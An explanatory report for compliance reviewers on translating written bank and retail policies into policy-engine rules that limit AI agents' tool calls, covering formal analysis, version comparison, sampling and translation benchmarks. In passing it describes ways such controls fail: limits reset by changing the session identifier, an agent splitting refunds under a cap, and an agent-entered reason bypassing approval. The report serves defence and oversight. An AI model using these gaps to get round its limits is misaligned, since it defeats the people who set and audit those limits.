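One of the retail bank's rules blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. Its English wording leaves open whether a refused or failed transfer counts. This matters if, in one session, the agent tries to transfer $30,000, then $25,000, then $10,000.

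Under either reading, the engine allows the first transfer and refuses the second, which would bring the total to $55,000. It also refuses the third if attempts count, because the total would be $65,000, but allows it if only completed transfers count, because the total would be $40,000.

The tool's rule counts attempts, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. In the code, `::request` refers to calls the agent made, and `::response` refers to calls that finished successfully. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that a sum of requests includes the call the engine is deciding on, but a sum of responses can't, because that call hasn't finished yet. Changing `::request` to `::response` would therefore make the rule check only the money that had already moved.

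The table gives the total that the engine would compare with $50,000 in each case:

| Transfer | Attempts count | Completed transfers count, plus the current one | `::request` simply replaced by `::response` |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30,000, allow | $30,000, allow | $0, allow |
| $25,000 | $55,000, refuse | $55,000, refuse | $30,000, allow |
| $10,000 | $65,000, refuse | $40,000, allow | $55,000, refuse |
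| Money moved | $30,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |

The rule in the right-hand column doesn't enforce the cap, because its sum leaves out the transfer being checked. An engineer who wants to count only completed transfers also has to add the current transfer's amount to the sum.

Even then, several transfers at once can exceed a cap. InfoQ retells AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. Because none has finished when the others arrive, a rule that sums responses has nothing to add up and allows all three, $6,000 in total. A rule that sums requests blocks the third.

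Counting attempts also has a drawback. If the agent mistakenly asks to transfer $300,000 instead of $300, the engine blocks the transfer but still adds the attempt to the total. The customer then can't transfer even $10 in that session for the next 12 hours. The compliance team should decide whether that is acceptable, but it can do so only if someone tells it that counting attempts was the tool's choice.

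AWS's pages are also inconsistent about what counts as an attempt. In the post about the retail bank, requests include transfers that the engine refused. But the platform's documentation defines a request event as "recorded for each authorized request" and classifies refused calls as errors, a separate kind of event. If "authorized" means "allowed", the refused $25,000 is not counted in the total, and the published rule would allow the last $10,000 after all.

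The engineer can send the three transfers through the engine using test accounts and show the officer what happens, so the officer doesn't have to settle this by reading. The test should run with enforcement on, because log-only mode would let the $25,000 transfer through, and the history behind the third decision might then differ from real use.

For a required earlier step, the outcome usually matters more than the attempt. The identity rule would be worthless if requesting a check were enough to satisfy it. Waiting periods need the outcome for a different reason. AWS gives a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule used `::request`, every transfer would match itself and the engine would refuse all of them.

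### Time windows, accounts and boundaries

AWS says "recently" has no translation, so a rule needs a stated period. Even a stated period can have two meanings. Suppose a customer with a limit of $50,000 a day transfers $40,000 at 11 p.m. and another $40,000 at 1 a.m. If the limit resets at midnight, both transfers are within it. If "a day" means the past 24 hours, the total is $80,000 and the engine blocks the second one. Dogwood always counts back from the current call, and AWS's *Temporal policies* gives 24 hours as the longest window allowed, so a monthly limit needs some other control.

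A rule also has to specify whether a limit applies to each account or to the customer as a whole. Suppose the limit is "no more than three transfers per hour", and a customer makes two transfers from a current account and two from a savings account within an hour. All four are allowed if transfers are counted per account, but the fourth breaks the limit if they are counted per customer. The retail bank's limit on refunds mentions the account, so its rule has a line that matches accounts. The $50,000 cap doesn't mention an account, and its rule adds together transfers from every account the agent handles in the session.

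A similar problem arises when a policy requires approval from two supervisors. A Dogwood rule can require two approvals, but AWS warns that Dogwood's `count` function counts events and can't establish that they came from different people. One supervisor could therefore satisfy the rule by approving twice.

"More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action, which AWS notes is usually the action the rule is meant to stop. The retail bank allows three attempted refunds per account in an hour. Its rule refuses an attempt when `n > 3`, where `n` is the number of attempts including the current one, so the engine refuses the fourth. With `n >= 3`, it would refuse the third. Money limits have the same problem, as with the retailer's refund of exactly $500.

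How a rule groups its conditions can change the decision. In its advice on writing policies in English, AWS lists "A or B and C" among the common mistakes. Suppose a bank allows a refund if the charge is disputed or the customer has a premium account and the amount is below $500. For a disputed charge of $2,000, the engine blocks the refund if the $500 limit covers both cases, and allows it if the limit applies only to premium customers. The compliance team has to add brackets to show which meaning it intended, because the sentence allows both.

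### Units, names and confidence scores

The refund rule compares the tool's amount with 2,500. If the tool works in cents, that caps refunds at $25, and the bank would find the mistake quickly because customers would complain. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone sets the limit to 250,000, thinking the tool works in cents, and it actually works in dollars, the rule would allow refunds of up to $250,000.

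Names can mislead in a similar way. One rule in AWS's documentation is supposed to allow a balance lookup only after two completed transfers to the same customer's account. It compares the destination account of each transfer with the customer number in the lookup. Both are strings of text, so the comparison is valid. But unless the bank uses the same string for a customer and an account, the two will never match and the engine will refuse every lookup.

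Rules about free text change meaning in a different way. The retail bank rejects any dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. A simple comparison can't detect one, so the rule sends the description to a separate checking service and refuses the filing if the service returns a confidence score of at least 0.2. The policy doesn't specify a threshold, and the tool used the service's default. The English rule covers every Social Security number, but the enforced rule covers whatever the service scores at 0.2 or higher, which may include some harmless numbers and miss some real ones.

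### Prohibitions written as permits

The English identity rule prohibits transfers unless the caller has passed a check, while the Dogwood version permits them if the caller has passed. The result is the same if this is the only permit for transfers, because Dogwood denies any action that no rule permits.

Now suppose that the bank's document also contains the sentence "Customers may transfer up to $1,000 between their own accounts." The tool could reasonably turn it into another permit:

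```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer", resource )
when { context.input.amount <= 1000 };
```

A caller who has not passed any identity check asks for a $900 transfer. The identity permit doesn't match the request, but the new permit does, so the engine allows the transfer. Each permit accurately translates its own English sentence, so an officer who checks them one at a time against those sentences will approve both. To see the mistake, someone has to read the two permits together.

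As with the retailer's refund limit, a forbid would still apply despite the broader permit. If the bank wrote the identity rule as `forbid ... unless`, followed by the same condition, the engine would refuse the $900 transfer.

AWS's tool used that safer form for a similar sentence, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. Under AWS's convention, a sentence that grants an ability becomes a permit and one that limits something becomes a forbid. A "do not ... unless" sentence seems to be a limit, but the tool treated it as a grant. An officer who sees "do not", "never" or "only" in the written policy should therefore check whether the rule starts with `forbid`, and ask why if it doesn't.

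The private bank's trading rules have this problem on a larger scale. Five of them are separate permits for the same trading tool. The one requiring approval for large trades permits any trade below $25,000 without further conditions. A $15,000 trade could therefore go ahead on an old price and in the wrong client's portfolio, even after the session had passed its $60,000 limit. AWS says a request proceeds "if all policies permit" it, but the engine needs only one matching permit when no forbid applies. If AWS had written the restrictions as forbids, a trade would have had to satisfy all of them.

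Rules can also combine to be too strict. The identity rule can match only if the engine has allowed the identity check, which needs its own permit. None of the six retail-bank rules that AWS prints permits that check. If they were the bank's only rules, the engine would refuse every identity check, and so every transfer. People don't need written permission to ask a caller security questions, so a document for human staff may well not include it. An engineer under pressure might fix the problem by permitting everything the agent does, which would leave transfers unprotected. Automated checks, covered next, can find some of these interactions.

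### Sentences that no rule can enforce

AWS describes four kinds of sentence that its tool sets aside:

- **A sentence that isn't about a particular action.** AWS's example is a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest and use sound professional judgement. No tool call or argument corresponds to it, so AWS recommends putting it in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.
- **A sentence that asks the engine to do something.** The bank might want Social Security numbers blacked out before a dispute is stored. A policy engine can allow or refuse a call, but it can't edit one.
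- **A sentence that the language can't express.** A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on federal bank holidays needs a calendar, and Dogwood has no function for the day of the week and no list of holidays.
- **A sentence that reaches beyond the session.** The bank can't limit a customer to ten transfers a day across several simultaneous sessions, because the engine looks only at the history of the current one.

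AWS suggests rewriting the sentence, moving it to a different control, or leaving it to people. Rewriting can change the policy. For example, Dogwood can refuse a filing that contains a Social Security number, but then the customer's dispute doesn't get filed, whereas blacking out the number would have let it go ahead. The compliance team should make that choice, not the engineer. The bank holiday rule could move to the transfer software, where an engineer can add a calendar.

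The sign-off should include the list of set-aside sentences because the file of rules does not include them. If the officer receives only that file, they will not review the duty to act in the customer's interest, although the bank still owes it. The officer can judge the list without help because it is in English. Each entry should include the name of the person responsible for the duty and a note of how that person will carry it out.

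The list won't be complete. It omits the $50,000 cap because the tool translated that sentence, but the cap has the same limitation as the ten-transfer rule. A customer who transfers $50,000 in one session can start another and transfer $50,000 more. The English sentence doesn't mention sessions, so an officer would naturally take it to cover all the customer's transfers in 12 hours. AWS warns in its documentation that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by changing the session identifier they supply. AWS also says that changing a temporal rule ends the sessions in progress and that new ones start with an empty history. An engineer who corrects an unrelated temporal rule therefore resets every running total to zero.

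AWS also sets a quota of 25 temporal rules per engine. Pogorelec reports that LoanLogics, a mortgage audit company, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Even if only a small share of those policies depend on earlier events, they won't all fit in one engine, and somebody will have to record which ones were left out.

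### Questions for the reviewer

An officer can ask an engineer the following questions without reading any Dogwood. The engineer should answer the first four by pointing to a line in the file or running a test.

| Gap | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A $50,000 cap that may or may not count refused transfers | What happens exactly at the limit, do refused attempts count, and whose actions does the engine add up? |
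| Dropped condition | An identity check that the caller doesn't have to pass | Which line of the rule covers each condition in the original document? |
| Mismatched units or names | A limit of 2,500 that turns out to be in cents | What does this argument contain, in what unit, and is it the same thing the policy refers to? |
| Interaction between rules | A permit for small transfers that bypasses the identity check | Which other permits cover this tool, and would the restriction still hold if one of them matched? |
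| Unenforceable duty | Acting in the customer's best financial interest | Who or what will carry out this duty, since the engine won't? |

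## What automated checks can show a reviewer

When a compliance officer asks whether a restriction would still hold if another permit were added, an engineer can try a few calls, but the answer depends on which calls the engineer thinks to try. Software can instead check every possible call, compare two versions of the rules, or run the rules on real traffic. All three give the officer something to read besides code.

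### How a solver searches for a bad refund

Formal analysis first turns the rules into a logical formula that describes every call the engine would allow. Someone then states a property that should hold, and a program called a solver searches for an allowed call that violates it. If no such call exists, the solver has proved the property. Any call it finds is a counterexample, which a reviewer can read as an ordinary refund request.

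Take the property "no refund above $500 without approval". Suppose the retailer's login system adds a `manager_approval` tag to the agent's token once a manager has agreed to a refund, and the engine holds two rules:

```
permit(principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
       action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund", resource)
when { principal.hasTag("username") &&
       principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" };

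forbid(principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
       action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund", resource)
when   { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { principal.hasTag("manager_approval") };
```

The solver looks for a refund call that meets all of these conditions:

```
caller is refund-agent                        // the permit matches
AND NOT (amount > 500 AND NOT approved)       // the forbid doesn't match
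AND amount > 500 AND NOT approved             // the call breaks the property
```

The last two lines contradict each other, so no such call exists. The property therefore holds for every amount, which testing sample refunds could not show.

Now suppose customers complain about slow refunds for faulty goods, and a hurried engineer widens the exception:

```
unless { principal.hasTag("manager_approval") ||
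         context.input.reason == "Defective product" };
```

The forbid no longer applies to a refund with that reason, so the contradiction disappears and the solver can return a call like this one:

| Caller | Amount | Reason entered | Manager's approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | $501 | Defective product | None | Allow |

An officer who can't read Cedar can still see that this refund should not go through. The agent itself enters the reason, so the edit effectively removes the limit. A solver may return any call that fits, including one for $7,340,112, so the engineer may need to ask for the smallest amount to get a readable example. The engineer should run the check again after the repair, because one counterexample doesn't show how many other faults remain.

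Because the formula covers all the rules in the engine, this check also catches a prohibition written as a permit when a broader permit allows the calls the prohibition was meant to block.

The weak point is the wording of the property, in which "approval" means only that the token has a tag. If a manager approves a $600 refund and the token stays valid for an hour, the agent could use it to refund $6,000 on a different order, and the solver would still report that the property holds. The retailer presumably wants a manager to have approved that particular refund, but these rules can't check that because the tag doesn't identify an order. The officer has a good chance of noticing this if the engineer writes out what counts as approval.

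### What Cedar's analysis tools report

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes two open-source tools. The first translates Cedar rules into formulas for a solver. Its developers proved the translation correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If the analysis finds that a property holds, the property holds for every request, and if it finds a failure, at least one request breaks the property.

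The second tool is a command-line program that compares two sets of rules or looks for faults within one set. It reports four kinds of fault:

| Finding | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowed permit | Another permit already allows everything this one allows | A permit for refunds under $500 beside one for any caller's refunds under $1,000 |
| Impossible condition | The permit can never match | The customer's tier must be both "Gold" and "Platinum" |
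| Forbid override | A forbid blocks everything the permit allows | Gold customers may get refunds under $100, but a forbid blocks their refunds under $500 |
| Complete denial | The rules refuse every call of a certain kind | A refund tool with no permit at all |

The shadowed permit matters to a compliance officer because it means that the $500 limit is not in force. An engineer may treat the same finding as a tidiness issue and delete the $500 permit as redundant.

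AWS's agent platform runs this analysis on rules that its model drafts from English. It also analyses the whole set when someone attaches rules to a gateway, and AWS says an error at that point stops the operation and returns a description of the problem. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* lists three faults the platform looks for in drafts: rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These are faults in almost any organisation's rules, so checking for them may not catch a refund limit that is too high for a particular retailer. A permit for refunds up to $1 million could pass a check for rules that always allow a call, because it doesn't allow every refund. The retailer has to state its own limit if it wants a solver to check it.

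An engineer can do this with the comparison tool by writing the property as a separate rule that permits any refund of $500 or less and any refund with the approval tag. The engine's rules satisfy the property if they are equivalent to that rule or less permissive. The tool would report the retailer's original pair as less permissive. After the hurried edit, it would report "incomparable", because the edited rules allow the $501 refund but still refuse callers other than refund-agent. AWS's sample output gives the verdict without an example call, so the engineer may have to do more work to produce the row that an officer can read.

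### Rules about past events

InfoQ reports that AWS built Dogwood as a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools don't cover temporal conditions. Temporal rules still get some checking, as in an AWS example that creates one with validation set to reject it on any finding. But that check is much weaker than a proof that transfers in a session can never exceed $50,000.

AWS released its Greenlight service in preview in December 2026. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, under rules that may depend on earlier events. According to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026), Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. For example, permission to read customer records and permission to send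 email might each be harmless until an agent has both.

Dickson also notes the limits that AWS documents. Some checks end without an answer. The analysis also assumes that each tool accurately reports what it did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". He adds that a mathematical proof can show that a rulebook is consistent with itself, but not that it is right.

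An officer should ask which rules depend on past events and what analysis, if any, covered them. If none did, the engineer can run sequences of calls, some simultaneous, that end just below, at and just above each limit.

### Comparing versions by their decisions

After the first review, most reviews cover a change to the rules. The usual tool compares the text of two files and marks the added or removed lines. Comparing decisions instead means finding the calls that would get different decisions under the old and new rules.

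This idea, called change-impact analysis, goes back to Margrave, a tool that Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented in 2005 in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*. According to *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026), Margrave analysed rules written in XACML and let users ask their own questions about a change. For example, a reviewer might ask which of the newly allowed calls came from temporary staff. The method suits a compliance officer because it can start without a list of properties, as long as there is an earlier version of the rules that somebody had good reason to trust.

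AWS gives an example of an edit that misleads on the page. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An engineer adds `&& context.input.orderQuantity > 200` to the exception. An extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so the permit now covers more orders, such as one for 73 limited-edition items. Cedar's comparison tool reports this:

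| Tool | New version compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Refunds | Equivalent |
| Bulk discounts | More permissive |

The other possible verdicts are "less permissive" and "incomparable", the latter meaning that each version allows something the other refuses. In a second example from AWS, an engineer splits one photo-sharing rule into three, including a forbid on private files, to make it easier to read. The verdict is "less permissive" because the forbid stops owners from opening their own private photos. Forbids are still the safer way to write a restriction, but they can block legitimate requests that the engineer wasn't thinking about.

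Agent platforms have started to consider automated comparison when choosing a policy language. According to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents is adopting Cedar partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable. This means that a program can, in principle, always work out the answer.

Changing `< 500` in the refund rule to `<= 500` or to `< 5000` produces the same verdict, "more permissive", so the officer needs to see some of the newly allowed calls to tell a correction from a serious mistake. A verdict of "equivalent" can also mislead. If the old version wrongly refused refunds of exactly $500, an equivalent version still does. If an engineer changes the refund tool from cents to dollars without changing the rules, the comparison will show no difference, although the same limit now allows refunds a hundred times as large.

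### Asking a language model to explain the rules

A reviewer could instead ask a language model what the rules do. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested how well this works on 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud. The policies came from an existing benchmark, which combines 41 policies that users had posted in forums with automatically altered versions of them. Each model explained a policy in English, then rebuilt it from that explanation in a fresh session. A solver checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests. Each model also predicted the decision on 20 requests per policy, half of which the policy allowed.

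The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, predicted 59.1% to 67.9% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their explanations of the original and rebuilt policies still scored 90.7% to 96.0% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The share of rebuilt policies that matched the original ranged from 36.0% to 93.7% for reasoning models and from 15.4% to 45.8% for models without reasoning.

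Grok 3 did best on all three measures. It rebuilt 93.7% of the policies correctly but predicted only 67.9% of the decisions, which suggests that a model can preserve a policy's structure when translating it into English and back without working out what the policy does. The Claude model was the outlier, with consistent explanations but poor reconstructions. An officer who compared only the explanations could easily have missed the difference. Newer models may well do better, so the percentages matter less than the method of checking a model's work by its decisions rather than by how well it reads.

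The researchers then gave the language model a smaller job. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, uses formal methods to work out exactly which files or other resources a policy gives access to. The result is a pattern that can be thousands of characters long. A language model shortens it, and the tool measures how closely the two versions match. In one example, a pattern of more than 4,000 characters became `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, which means the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another. The term "neurosymbolic" in the title refers to this combination of a neural network with symbolic logic.

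For 497 of the 546 Amazon policies that allowed anything, the short pattern matched the long one exactly, at least for names of up to 100 characters. For 27, the two patterns had essentially nothing in common. The researchers advise accepting only exact matches in reviews where mistakes have serious consequences. A reviewer who followed that advice would have received the unreadable long pattern for about one policy in eleven.

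They also tried the tool on 41 people, mostly graduate students and software engineers. Each person answered questions from the raw policy first and then with the tool:

| Task | Correct from the raw policy | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens up | 61% | 100% |
| Give one example outside the intended area | 71% | 85% |
| Say what a rewrite newly allows (nothing) | 44% | 95% |
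| Say what a rewrite no longer allows (nothing) | 39% | 93% |

The last two rows support comparing versions by their decisions. The rewrite changed the text but no decisions, and most people who read the text reported changes that weren't there. The second row's improvement could be chance. Everyone reviewed the same policies first without the tool and then with it, so practice helped somewhat, though Vatsa and colleagues calculate that it can't easily account for the large gains. The participants had moderate experience with Amazon's cloud, and few compliance officers could read the patterns that the tool produces. The finding that trained people misread changes in code applies best to agents' permission rules. It is still unclear whether a summary would help a lay reviewer as much.

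### Log-only mode and replay

Formal analysis covers calls that nobody has made, but it can't show whether the rules suit customers' actual requests. To check that, the retailer can run the engine in log-only mode for a few weeks and have the officer compare its recorded decisions with the written policy. The officer should read the calls that the engine would have refused and a random sample of those it would have allowed. It is best to decide each case from the policy before seeing the engine's decision, because it is easy to find reasons for an answer one has already seen.

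Log-only mode has two drawbacks. It blocks nothing, so somebody may have to approve refunds by hand while it runs. It also changes what the agent does next. Under enforcement, an agent that fails to refund $800 might try two refunds of $400. In log-only mode the $800 refund goes through, so the log contains no examples of the agent splitting a refund, which is the behaviour that most needs checking.

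In a replay, an engineer runs a proposed version of the rules on recorded calls and lists the decisions that would change, without moving any money. Pogorelec reports that Greenlight shows teams which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. An officer should also ask for a list of the calls that the change would newly allow, since these are the ones that could lose money. That list may be short even if the change is risky, because the record may hold few of the relevant calls. If the old rules always refused refunds above $500, for example, staff may have stopped sending such requests to the agent.

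### What 300 correct decisions establish

Suppose the officer checks 300 logged calls and finds no wrong decisions. If the engine actually decided 1% of calls wrongly, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

Any higher error rate would make a clean run of 300 trials even less likely, so the officer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives this upper limit approximately. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a single wrong decision among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

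Even 1% may be too many, because at 10,000 refunds a month it would mean 100 wrong decisions. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops (the exact figure is nearer 37%). He meant the agent's own errors, but the same arithmetic applies here.

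Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. An agent's calls often aren't independent, because it may retry a failed call five times or make 25 similar calls in one conversation. If the 300 calls came from 12 conversations and the calls within each were practically identical, the officer would effectively have 12 trials. With no errors in 12 trials, the officer could only conclude that the error rate is below about 22%.

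The officer's trials also have to represent the calls the agent will make later. A trial in October may include few returns, which are more common in January, and a new version of the model may fill in the tool's arguments differently. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for a kind of call that the rules get wrong and then repeat it. An average error rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't show how often the rules will fail against them.

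A policy engine that mishandles a certain kind of call gives the same wrong answer every time, so a reviewer can find the error only if the sample includes that kind of call. If one refund in 500 is for exactly $500, a random sample of 300 refunds will include none of them more than half the time. The officer should add such cases by hand but must keep them separate from the 300, because including them would make the sample unrepresentative.

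### A one-page review sheet

The results of these checks for each sentence of the written policy fit on one page. The sheet below is a proposal that has not been tested in an experiment. In this example, the retailer is replacing its original $500 permit with the permit and forbid from the start of this section, as they were before the hurried edit.

| Entry | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | "Service staff may refund up to $500 for faulty goods, once per order; a manager approves anything larger." |
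| Rule | One permit for refund-agent; one forbid above $500 unless the token has a manager's approval tag (code attached) |
| Allowed at the boundary | $500 without approval; $501 with approval |
| Refused at the boundary | $501 without approval, even if the reason is "Defective product" |
| Properties proved | No refund above $500 unless the token has the approval tag. Result: proved for all calls |
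| Changes since the last approval | More permissive. Newly allowed: refunds of exactly $500, and larger ones with the tag. Newly refused: none |
| Trial results | Number of calls and conversations checked, the dates, and any wrong decisions |
| Not enforced | Whether the goods are faulty; one refund per order; whether the manager approved this particular refund |

The officer should copy the source sentence from the original document and write down the expected decisions at the boundary before the engineer runs anything. Software can fill in the actual decisions, the proofs and the changes. A proof result needs three possible values ("proved", "counterexample" and "no answer") because solvers sometimes run out of time. In the study by Vatsa and colleagues, the solver ran out of time in 26 of 546 comparisons between policies.

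An engineer may want to add an English back-translation of the rule, but it should not replace the boundary cases, because the officer can check a decision on a $501 refund against the policy manual without trusting anyone's paraphrase.

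## Benchmark tests of language models that translate or follow written policies

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of sentences or tasks with a method for scoring the answers, to estimate how often a language model misreads a policy. An officer can't tell this from reading a back-translation of a rule the model wrote. Some benchmarks test how well a model translates written policy into enforceable rules. Others test how well agents follow a policy by their own judgement, with no policy engine to block violations.

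### How NGAC-IR translates a sentence

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes NGAC-IR, a translation system published in November. Its rules follow Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a NIST standard that stores a policy as a network of people, resources and groups. An NGAC policy can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and containments. A prohibition overrides a permission, as a forbid overrides a permit in Cedar. An obligation is something the system must do when an event happens. A containment records that one thing belongs to another, for example that a medical ID number belongs to a patient's record.

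The system works in four steps:

1. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence. A grammar restricts what the model can write, so it can't omit a required field or put a resource where a person belongs.
2. A compiler, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, turns the templates into an NGAC policy. Each rule keeps the number of its source sentence.
3. A program writes each rule back as an English sentence, and a separate call to the language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simpler checks, which use no model, look for other signs of a misreading.
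4. A person reviews the sentences that these checks flag, corrects the template where necessary and runs the compiler again.

For the sentence "Students cannot register after registration closes", the template would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Prohibition |
| Who | Student |
| Action | Register |
| Resource | Course |
| Strength | Must not |
| Condition | After registration has closed |

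A compliance officer could probably review this table more easily than the finished policy, although nobody has tested that. But the template has no field for quantities, so it can't record the retailer's $500 and "once per order" limits.

The researchers ran NGAC-IR on 714 sentences with Qwen3.8-27B, which an organisation can run on its own server without sending its policies to an outside company. All 714 templates compiled with the grammar and 32 failed without it, but the grammar made almost no difference to how many rules were right. As with AWS's validation of Dogwood rules, a rule can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning.

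To measure meaning, the researchers compared the rules with each source sentence and marked them as correct, as having a minor problem, or as an error. They call a sentence's rules faithful if they contain no error. This table combines their marks with the results of the automated checks:

| Mark | Sentences | Flagged for review | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 550 | 25 | 525 |
| Minor problem | 133 | 24 | 109 |
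| Error | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 714 | 75 (10.5%) | 639 |

The researchers count the sentences in the first two rows as faithful, and these make up 95.7% of the total. The other systems they compared scored between 83.9% and 90.3%.

The 95.7% figure depends on which problems count as minor. One is a name that is "too general", as when a rule refers to appointments but the sentence mentions only upcoming ones. In access control, this can give people access that the policy doesn't allow. The stricter figure, 77.0%, is more useful to an approver who wants every detail right.

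### What the back-translation check missed

In 18 of the 31 errors, the system recorded a permission or duty only as a containment (one thing belonging to another). For example, if a sentence says a health worker is "presented with" a list of conflicting appointments, the system might record that the list belongs to the software and give nobody permission to see it. Under default deny, the worker would be refused access, which is inconvenient but does not leak data. In seven other errors, the system gave an obligation the wrong trigger, and in four it dropped a condition.

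The checks found 17 of the 18 containment errors but missed three of the four dropped conditions. The design of the back-translation check helps explain this. It tests whether the source sentence states the rule, but not whether the rule covers everything in the sentence, so it is better at finding something wrong in a rule than something missing from it. If a model turned the retailer's policy into "Service staff may refund up to $500 for faulty goods", the rule could easily pass because the policy does state that, even though the rule has lost "once per order".

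The researchers also planted 650 errors in existing policies, and the back-translation check found 94.6% of them. It caught every error that swapped a permission and a prohibition, and 86.7% of those that changed the action. But none of the six kinds of planted error was a dropped condition, so the 94.6% doesn't measure the check's main weakness.

The same model had written and judged the rules, so it might have repeated its own misreadings. When Habib and colleagues used a model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge, the checks found 24 of the 31 real errors instead of 26. Using both judges adds little expense, but the checks then found 27 errors, only one more than with the original judge alone.

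Conditions can also disappear after the check. NIST's Policy Machine, the software that enforced the finished policies, can't test a condition. With the basic version of the policy file, it therefore grants 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) at all times, although the written policy allows them only under certain conditions. A stricter version, which the researchers recommend, leaves those permissions out, so the Policy Machine refuses the requests and other software has to check the conditions. An officer who has approved the templates still needs to ask which version is running.

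### Faithfulness and exact match

Most earlier studies scored a translation by exact match, which means that it counts as correct only if it is identical to the rules one annotator wrote. By that measure, the same NGAC-IR output looks much worse:

| Source of the sentences | Sentences | Exact match | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (iTrust), first set | 234 | 53.0% | 97.4% |
| Health records (iTrust), second set | 351 | 37.0% | 93.4% |
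| University course registration | 75 | 64.0% | 97.3% |
| Conference management | 54 | 29.6% | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from choices that don't affect the meaning. An annotator might write `appointment_detail` for a resource that the system calls `appointment_details`. Annotators might also disagree on whether "the system displays the list" is a containment or an obligation. On the conference sentences, a simpler translator whose examples followed the annotators' habits matched the annotators on 74.1% of sentences, but only 79.6% of its output was faithful.

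A high exact-match score can be misleading too. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's earlier system, which matched the annotators' rules on all but 7 of the 714 sentences. When the researchers later checked the system's output against the sentences themselves, they found 70 errors. If both papers scored the same output, at least 63 of those errors must also be in the annotators' rules. An officer who hears that a tool is 99% accurate should therefore ask who wrote the reference answers and whether anybody checked them against the policy.

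Faithfulness is the better measure, but it requires judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets out an ideal test in which the text and the rules lead to the same decision in every possible situation. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous. Habib and colleagues marked the answers for NGAC-IR themselves, with help from a language model. They hid which system had produced each answer, which makes the comparison between systems fair, but they may still have misread what a sentence's owner intended.

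For example, they decided that "is presented with" gives the named person permission to view something, and they built a check that looks for that phrase and a few like it. The check flagged 11 sentences, and 10 of these were errors, more than a third of the 26 errors caught. It would catch far fewer in a manual that seldom uses those phrases.

### Why structural checks missed broader permissions

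Text2NGAC runs five structural tests on the finished policy but has no back-translation check. The tests include checks of whether every sentence appears in the policy, whether each rule links the right kinds of things and whether two rules conflict. To measure these tests, the researchers planted errors in policies that had passed them. The tests caught 915 of 918 structural faults, such as deleted, reversed or duplicated rules.

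They caught only 11 of 120 errors (9.2%) in which a rule named a broader resource than its sentence did. For example, a sentence might let a health worker see a patient's medical ID number, while the planted rule lets the worker see the whole patient record. The rule links a person to a resource, has a source sentence and conflicts with nothing. A test of whether the worker can see the number passes because the number is part of the record, and no test checks what else the worker can now see.

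NGAC-IR's back-translation check found 109 of the same 120 errors because it compares the rule with the sentence. Several of the 11 it missed may not be errors. For example, one planted change replaced "notification" with "acceptance" in a sentence about notifications of acceptance and rejection.

Text2NGAC also tested policies that had been reworded without changing their meaning. With a single model doing the translation, the share of rules with the right meaning fell from 80.6% to 61.1% on one set of health-record sentences, and from 92.1% to 73.7% on the conference sentences. The full system, which uses several models, fell from 50.0% to 42.1% on the conference sentences. That last test had only 38 sentences, so the drop could be chance. Still, a compliance team that rewrites its manual in plainer English shouldn't assume that the new text will produce the same rules.

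Model updates can have a similar effect. Between two versions of the same DeepSeek model, exact match fell from 80.8% to 58.5% on one set of sentences and rose from 83.3% to 87.0% on another. If the supplier updates the model that drafts an organisation's rules, earlier accuracy tests no longer apply.

### Translation into Rego

Two studies by engineers at Apple translate policies into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. In both papers, the engineers write that they chose Rego partly for its readable syntax and that this syntax lets non-technical users validate the output, but they didn't test this with such users.

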